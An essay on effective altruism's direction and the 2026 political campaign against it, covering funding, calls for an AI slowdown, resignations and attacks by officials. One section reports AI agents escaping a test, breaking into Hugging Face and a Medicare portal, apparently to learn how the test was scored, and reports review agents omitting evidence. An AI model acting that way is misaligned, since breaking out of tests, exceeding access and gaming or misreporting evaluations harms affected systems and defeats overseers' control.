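The movement also still funds global health. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, partly because it expected more money for such work. Singer (2026), in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, credits donors with directing $1.4 billion to charities that should save more than 340,000 lives. If AI fortunes pay for malaria nets, global health work could receive a smaller share of the movement's spending and still save more people every year.

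In his essay, MacAskill tried to settle the movement's direction. Some members thought effective altruism had been a useful starting point for AI safety and could now fade away. Others wanted to return to work on poverty and animals. MacAskill proposed instead that the movement keep its existing causes and also prepare society for life after AGI, which would include guarding against AI-enabled coups, mass persuasion by AI, and disputes over who controls space.

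He suggested that about half of the movement's online debate should concern the transition to AGI, and that at least 30% of its teaching should cover causes outside the usual list. Around 15% of members would work mainly on the newer causes, rising to 30% or more. He expected hundreds of people to have large sums to give because of AI, and thought knowing how to spend the money would be harder than raising it.

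MacAskill answers the complaint that AI is crowding out everything else by arguing that AI is a prediction about the world that affects every cause, rather than a single cause. He says a development economist who takes the prediction seriously will ask how poor countries can share in the gains. That is a reasonable answer if he is right about AI. But at least half of the 16 causes on his sample list are about AI, and someone who joined to fight malaria could fairly say that AI would still crowd out other work, even if it were listed as several causes.

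One reader objected that MacAskill was judging the movement by its ideas rather than its work. The reader pointed out that GiveWell had just raised a record $310 million in a year from donors other than Open Philanthropy. MacAskill replied that doing a lot of good is not the same as doing the most good, and that movements tend to get stuck on old priorities.

Bouchard (2025) complained in *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* that the movement, which began by measuring charities rigorously, now accepted forecasts of AGI based on intuition and dubious graphs. Bouchard expected AI investment to collapse and hoped the shock would make members think again.

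Progress in AI has since made parts of that post out of date, including its claim that AI could do little of practical value for businesses. Share prices could still collapse. Bouchard thought a collapse would leave the movement's funding intact, but that is less likely now that so many donors have pledged AI shares.

A reader replied that even a 10% chance of transformative AI within the decade justified what the movement was spending on AI. Another answered that this depended on how else the movement could use the money. If nuclear war or another disaster has a 1–2% chance of wrecking civilisation each year, and transformative AI takes decades to arrive, this reader argued, the movement may be spending too much on AI.

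Effective altruists have funded both a laboratory that sped up AI development and campaigners who want to stop it. A third participant wrote that both gifts might have been mistakes, but that it is hard to believe both were good causes. A defender of the movement's whole record on AI could reply that the right policy changed between 2017 and 2025, as AI became more dangerous. That defence works only for donors who have stopped supporting AI companies, and many of the new donors still own shares in them.

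Fast progress in AI has helped the movement find donors more than recruits. MacAskill observed that AI safety groups were often displacing effective altruism groups at universities and that AI safety fellowships were growing very quickly. Students who worry about AI no longer need to join effective altruism first to find a job in the field. Those who join AI companies can start on about $1 million a year, including shares, by his estimate, while public campaigners earn far less and receive more abuse.

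## July to December 2026: calls for a slowdown and the campaign against the movement

In September 2026 the Trump administration began attacking effective altruism by name. Over the summer, AI agents had broken into outside computer systems, and people who built AI had asked for slower development. Officials and their allies blamed the movement for the alarm about AI.

### The break-in and the calls to slow down

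On 21 July OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that OpenAI agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face. METR and the safety research group Redwood Research investigated. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), the investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents had mainly been trying to find out how OpenAI scored the test.

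The investigators used other AI agents to help review about 1,300 very long transcripts. MINT Research reports that those agents left out evidence, made errors and sounded overconfident. Major findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied more complete data, so outsiders depended on the company they were investigating.

An OpenAI agent had also breached an Australian Medicare portal in June. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the government did not learn of it until September. Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own agents too.

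Congress reacted to the Hugging Face incident within two days. On 23 July Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced an amended bill called the FRONTIER Act.

On 28 July, AI company employees published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to help build the means to pace automated AI development. This is a more modest request than an immediate slowdown. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the number of signatories at 1,134, while Wang gives 1,300.

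Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in early September reached far more people. Coxon, 27, had helped train models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. His post accusing both companies of gambling with humanity's survival had more than a hundred million readers within a day. Kanchwala (2026), in *'Attempted Coup'*, lists two departures from Google DeepMind made public around the same time. Bilal Chughtai, a safety researcher, resigned and warned that humanity might be running out of time. Josh Engels had left for METR three weeks earlier because he doubted that current systems were safe enough to start improving themselves.

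On 11 September Dario Amodei said that Anthropic and its rivals must slow down. He promised to give outside evaluators access inside the company, and asked the US government for an exemption from competition law so that rivals could coordinate on safety. Without one, an agreement between competitors to delay their products might be illegal. Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match Anthropic, and Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis also supported a slowdown.

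Two days later, reporters asked President Trump about it at his golf resort in Ireland. He said that "whoever wins with AI wins" and blamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that he said would not happen. The next day he told Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that the whole thing was a hoax.

Trump also had an economic reason to object. *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?* (Futrelle, 2026), an article in the left-wing magazine The Nation, attributes a plunge in chip shares to Amodei's remarks. Nolan and Forlini report that the administration feared a slowdown would hurt the stock market and help China.

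### An old quarrel and a new enemy

Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had wanted a contract with no restrictions on how the armed forces could use Anthropic's AI, and Anthropic had refused. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth mocked the company's principles as "defective altruism" and accused it of trying to "strong arm" the military.

In mid-September the Pentagon posted a picture of Trump with a raised fist and the words "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Gold (2026) reported in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* that the post was part of a wider series of pro-AI memes in which the administration cast effective altruists as the enemy.

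A memo attacking the movement began to circulate in the White House the following week. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained it for *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* and found that a political adviser to Trump from outside the White House had written it. The memo accused the movement of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families" and said it had "built the AI-doom pipeline". Under the label "The Anthropic knot", it listed Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and her husband Holden Karnofsky.

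Those family and professional ties are real, though Anthropic plays them down. Amanda Askell, an early employee, said effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization". But the memo also covered abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds, and Curi and Caputo note that it did not directly connect any of these to Amodei. Like the acronym TESCREAL, the memo invited readers to blame each person for the beliefs of anyone in the group.

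Amodei was also an odd choice as the face of "doomerism". In January he had told readers of *The Adolescence of Technology* to avoid it and had called the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling. His political views and his quarrel with the Pentagon probably did as much to make him a target as his views on extinction. One senior official told Curi and Caputo that the White House had earlier advised against a meeting because Amodei was "a little too weird" for Trump.

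David Sacks was arguing against the movement before the events of summer 2026. In November 2025, eight months before the Hugging Face disclosure, Roytburg (2025) reported that Sacks blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist donors. Sacks also claims that companies such as Anthropic talk about safety to obtain rules that will hurt their competitors.

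The longest attack came from Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells software to the American military. On 14 September, in *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, Sankar (2026) called effective altruism the "unseen force" behind talk of AI safety. He described "overlapping institutions and fortunes" aimed at restricting ordinary Americans' access to AI. He compared the people giving the warnings to Lenin's vanguard, a small group of revolutionaries who thought their insight into the future entitled them to rule.

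His employer, Palantir, has an interest in the outcome. Its products run on other companies' frontier models, so a supplier that refuses military uses is a problem for Palantir as well as for the Pentagon. Fortune (2026) reported the view of its chief executive, Alex Karp, that the government would not let AI companies dictate how it used their technology.

In October Sankar told CBS that the movement was a "millenarian doomsday cult" and that "the vast majority" of American AI researchers shared its outlook. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Palantir’s CTO claims AI researchers are smoking*, notes that Sankar gave no evidence that so many researchers shared it. Sankar also gave none for his claim that many researchers had taken up cigarettes to show how sure they were that AI would cure cancer.

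Fear of AI is common among researchers, but it does not imply that they are effective altruists. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 people who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. The movement's committed core numbers only a few thousand people across all its causes, so most of these researchers can hardly belong to it. Katja Grace, who led the survey, has ties to the movement, which is a reason to check how she worded the questions but not evidence that her respondents are members.

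### Shared funders and the claim of a plan

The Stanford Review's investigation in late October went further than Sankar by naming specific people and payments. Wang claims that effective altruists planned to win support for a government-imposed slowdown, and used the break-in, the employees' letter and Coxon's resignation to do it. The table lists the main links he documents.

| Documented link | What Wang takes it to suggest | What it leaves open |
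|---|---|---|
| Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the letter | The movement was behind it | Why more than 1,100 employees agreed to sign |
| Page Hedley of Guidelight has had an account on the movement's forum since 2015 and spoke at its 2016 conference | Guidelight has its roots in the movement | Whether anyone else in the movement directs its work |
| Hedley was a director at Longview Philanthropy in 2024–25, and Longview received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund | A connection to Bankman-Fried's money | The fund dissolved in 2022, before Hedley held that post |
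| Steven Adler of Guidelight gave money in April to a political committee funded mainly by a group that Anthropic finances | Adler and Anthropic share political aims | Whether they discussed the letter; the gift came three months before the break-in became public |
| Anthropic ranks first among Obernolte's campaign contributors and second among Lieu's | The company has influence over both men | Whether it asked for either bill |

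These links make it reasonable to say that people with ties to effective altruism helped organise the letter. Its readers deserved to know that, and the two nonprofits' role was public.

Wang's best argument is the timing. The letter came out a week after OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, and collecting more than a thousand signatures from competing companies usually takes time, so the organisers may well have started earlier. But campaigners who expect accidents often prepare for them, as people who want stricter building rules do for fires. Showing that the plan was premeditated would take other evidence, such as messages from before July in which the organisers agreed what to do after an accident, or a funder's instructions to a group it supported.

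Shared funders and colleagues are also to be expected in a small field. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was for years the main source of money for AI safety, so its grantees can be found on almost every side of a safety debate. A better test would compare the letter's organisers with those of other political campaigns. The White House memo also had an outside author, and several officials used its themes within days of each other, which few people would call a conspiracy.

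Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term AGI, made a similar accusation about Coxon's resignation in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). He says that Coxon feared AGI and belonged to the doomers' network before joining either company, and that the network helped him publicise his exit. Goertzel still thinks Coxon's fear is sincere. If Goertzel's account is right, many readers were wrong to imagine Coxon as an ordinary programmer suddenly alarmed by his own work. That would not affect whether his warning was true, and people who leave a powerful company to criticise it commonly get help with the press.

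### Criticism from the left

Several left-wing writers rejected the administration's story without defending the movement. Futrelle calls the talk of a globalist plot a conspiracy theory that had circulated on the American right for some time. He cites a Breitbart columnist who wrote in May that the real existential risk was letting effective altruists control AI. But he argues that the movement's excesses are far worse than its fear of AI, and that what began as an effort to improve charity has become something much stranger.

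These criticisms share a focus on money. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argues that the Silicon Valley elite embraced the movement because it justified their hoarding of wealth. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) complains that framing AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centres and AI weapons, while executives get rich.

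Lennard's complaint is close to Timnit Gebru's, and Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are again evidence against it as a claim about ordinary readers. It is stronger as a claim about the news in September, when for about two weeks most of the coverage concerned what a few chief executives and the president thought about extinction. A town fighting a data centre over its water supply would have struggled to get the same attention.

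These critics and the administration both dislike the movement, but they want different things from the government. Trump promised not to "hinder or stifle" the AI industry, whereas critics who oppose data centres and AI weapons presumably want the government to restrict it.

### Bengio's advice to leave

On 8 October the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), an essay that contradicts the argument for having careful people at the frontier. 80,000 Hours had judged some safety jobs at frontier AI companies to be among the best available.

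The effects of following Bengio's advice would depend on who left. Coxon had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, so a company that loses many people like him may build new models more slowly. Chughtai and Engels worked on safety. If only people like them leave, the company can train models just as fast but has fewer employees looking for faults. Engels moved to METR, an outside tester that can test models from several companies but sees only what each company agrees to show it.

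The public also learned more about employees' fears from one resignation than from years of technical papers. Each further resignation would probably have less effect, and once the worried employees had gone, nobody would be left inside to resign in protest.

### Replies from the movement

Peter Singer answered the Pentagon on 20 October by contrasting the lives saved by the movement's charities with the administration's cuts to foreign aid, which he said had probably caused hundreds of thousands of preventable deaths. He also said that effective altruists had warned a decade earlier that AI might not do what people wanted, and that the break-ins had proved them right. He did not consider himself a doomer and thought AI could go well.

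Although Singer defends the movement, he writes that effective altruists "have inspired leaders at AI labs" to call for slower development, which is roughly what Sacks and Sankar allege. He disagrees with them about whether this was good and whether the people involved were open about it.

Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism was more conciliatory. In the AFP article that eNCA published in November, he said effective altruism's ideas were "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes" and that the movement could explain them better. He treated the attention as an opportunity and pointed to good attendance at the New York conference as a sign of recovery after FTX. He also rejected equating effective altruism with AI safety.

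Sjir Hoeijmakers, who heads Giving What We Can, told AFP it was good that the movement had no leader, even if "sometimes the story doesn't get told". The lack of a leader was a practical disadvantage in September, when the White House could repeat one simple accusation and nobody had the authority to answer for the whole movement.

Abi Olvera tries to separate the movement from its most alarmed members. She says that only one wing of AI safety thinks AI is more than 50% likely to kill everyone, and that William MacAskill was disappointed by that wing's best-known book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Most of the people she knows in the field work on narrower problems, such as computer chips, cyberattacks and export controls. She adds that the field now trains its own recruits, many of whom join because they care about AI and its risks, not because of effective altruism.

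If so, the memo's "pipeline" is at least partly out of date, because effective altruism is no longer what draws many people to the field. But Olvera also believes, after many conversations, that members of the alarmed wing who see a real chance of extinction, but one below 50%, outnumber those who truly believe it is 50% or more. She thinks they project certainty to make people act. Her impression comes from people she happens to know, so it may be wrong. If it is right, Sankar has a fair complaint about honesty, though a smaller chance of extinction could still be a good reason to slow down.

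### What the polls measure

Public opinion on AI did not move the way the administration wanted. Nolan and Forlini report that hostility to AI seemed to grow after the campaign began, and they cite a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Singer cites a Quinnipiac poll in which more than two-thirds of Americans were concerned about the pace of AI development.

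The campaign may have helped to spread the warnings it attacked, but these polls can't show whether it did, because in the same weeks Americans were also hearing about Coxon's resignation, new details of the break-in and the chief executives' own warnings. To isolate the campaign's effect, a pollster would have to show the administration's messages to some people and not to others, then compare their answers.

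Singer also reports, citing The Economist, that most people who know the movement's principles support it. That is much weaker than majority support nationwide. The vast majority of Americans have never heard of effective altruism, according to Futrelle, and people who choose to learn about a movement often like it already.

Recruitment is unlikely to be the main reason people fear AI, since the movement has a few thousand committed members and well over a hundred million adults are afraid. The movement could have influenced them indirectly, by paying for research and training people who then appeared in the news. Nadav Brandes, the geneticist at the New York conference, told AFP that without the movement's pioneers nobody would take the issue very seriously even today. But most of that summer's alarming stories came from the chief executives and the agents.

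### Accused of both

By November, critics were accusing the movement of holding AI back and of being too close to the industry to stop it, and some made both accusations. Gizmodo's *Palantir CTO Thinks AI-Driven Mass Unemployment Is a 'Fundraising Shtick'* describes an earlier interview in which Sankar said that Silicon Valley's doomerism helped the leading laboratories raise money by making their technology sound powerful. Such fundraising speeds up AI development, yet about a year later he was attacking similar warnings as an attempt to restrict it.

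The two complaints can fit together. A company might impress investors with the power of its models, then ask the government for rules that only a rich company can afford to follow, so that it grows faster while its smaller rivals slow down. Sacks accuses Anthropic of something like this.

Alexander replies that the executives gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote, and in many cases before they worked in the industry. He also says that experts without ties to big companies are just as worried. This is good evidence that the fear is sincere, but weaker evidence about why executives favour particular rules, because an executive who fears extinction can still favour the version of a law that suits the company.

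The two charges can also each be true of different people. A donor who paid to build AI faster by buying Anthropic shares in 2021 may identify as an effective altruist, and so may an organiser of the 2026 letter who wants the means to slow AI down. Both charges can even be true of one person, such as Amodei. Six weeks after he called for a slowdown, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, and the sale gave it money to spend on growth.

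Whether the movement sped up or slowed down AI also depends on the period considered. Suppose its early money and staff brought transformative AI forward by 12 months, and the campaigns of 2026 eventually delay it by three. Transformative AI would still arrive nine months sooner than without the movement. A critic who blamed effective altruists for speeding AI up would be right overall, and Sacks would be right about 2026. If a month's delay is worth more when AI is close to being dangerous, as Carl Shulman thinks, the three-month delay might still do more good than an average three months of the earlier speedup did harm.

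The three months are so far hypothetical. In October, a month after Anthropic's chief executive called for a slower pace, METR found that the company's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before. A month is too short to test his promise fairly, but anyone who says the movement has already slowed AI down should be able to name a model it delayed.

### Amodei's plan and Sacks's answer

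Amodei proposed legislation for frontier AI companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Companies would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators on their premises. The government could block a dangerous training run. A company with a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

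The waiting period would directly slow development. If a company produced a much stronger model every six months and the wait added its full length to each cycle, the cycle would grow to eight or nine months, and progress would fall to 75% or 67% of its former pace. The effect would probably be smaller in practice, because engineers could prepare data and computers while they waited. Companies would also argue about which models counted as "much stronger".

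Sacks dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", in which an industry writes its own rules for its own benefit (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). The charge has some force against the testing requirements, because Anthropic can pay for evaluators and lawyers much more easily than a new competitor can. It explains the waiting period less well, since that would bind the companies with the strongest models first and give those behind them two or three months to catch up. Anthropic would be among the companies held back, unless it expected its rivals to be ahead.

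A waiting period in American law would not bind Chinese companies, which is the administration's main objection to any slowdown. Amodei's plan therefore works only if the American lead is longer than the wait or China accepts something similar.

The plan was still a proposal in early December, and the attacks on effective altruism had continued after the midterm elections. In Fortune on 5 December, Scharpf reminded effective altruists that they had not invented cost-effective philanthropy. A day later the conservative site Townhall published *The Inhumanity of Effective Altruism* (Atwell, 2026), which argued that the movement and "AI-driven morality" harm people.
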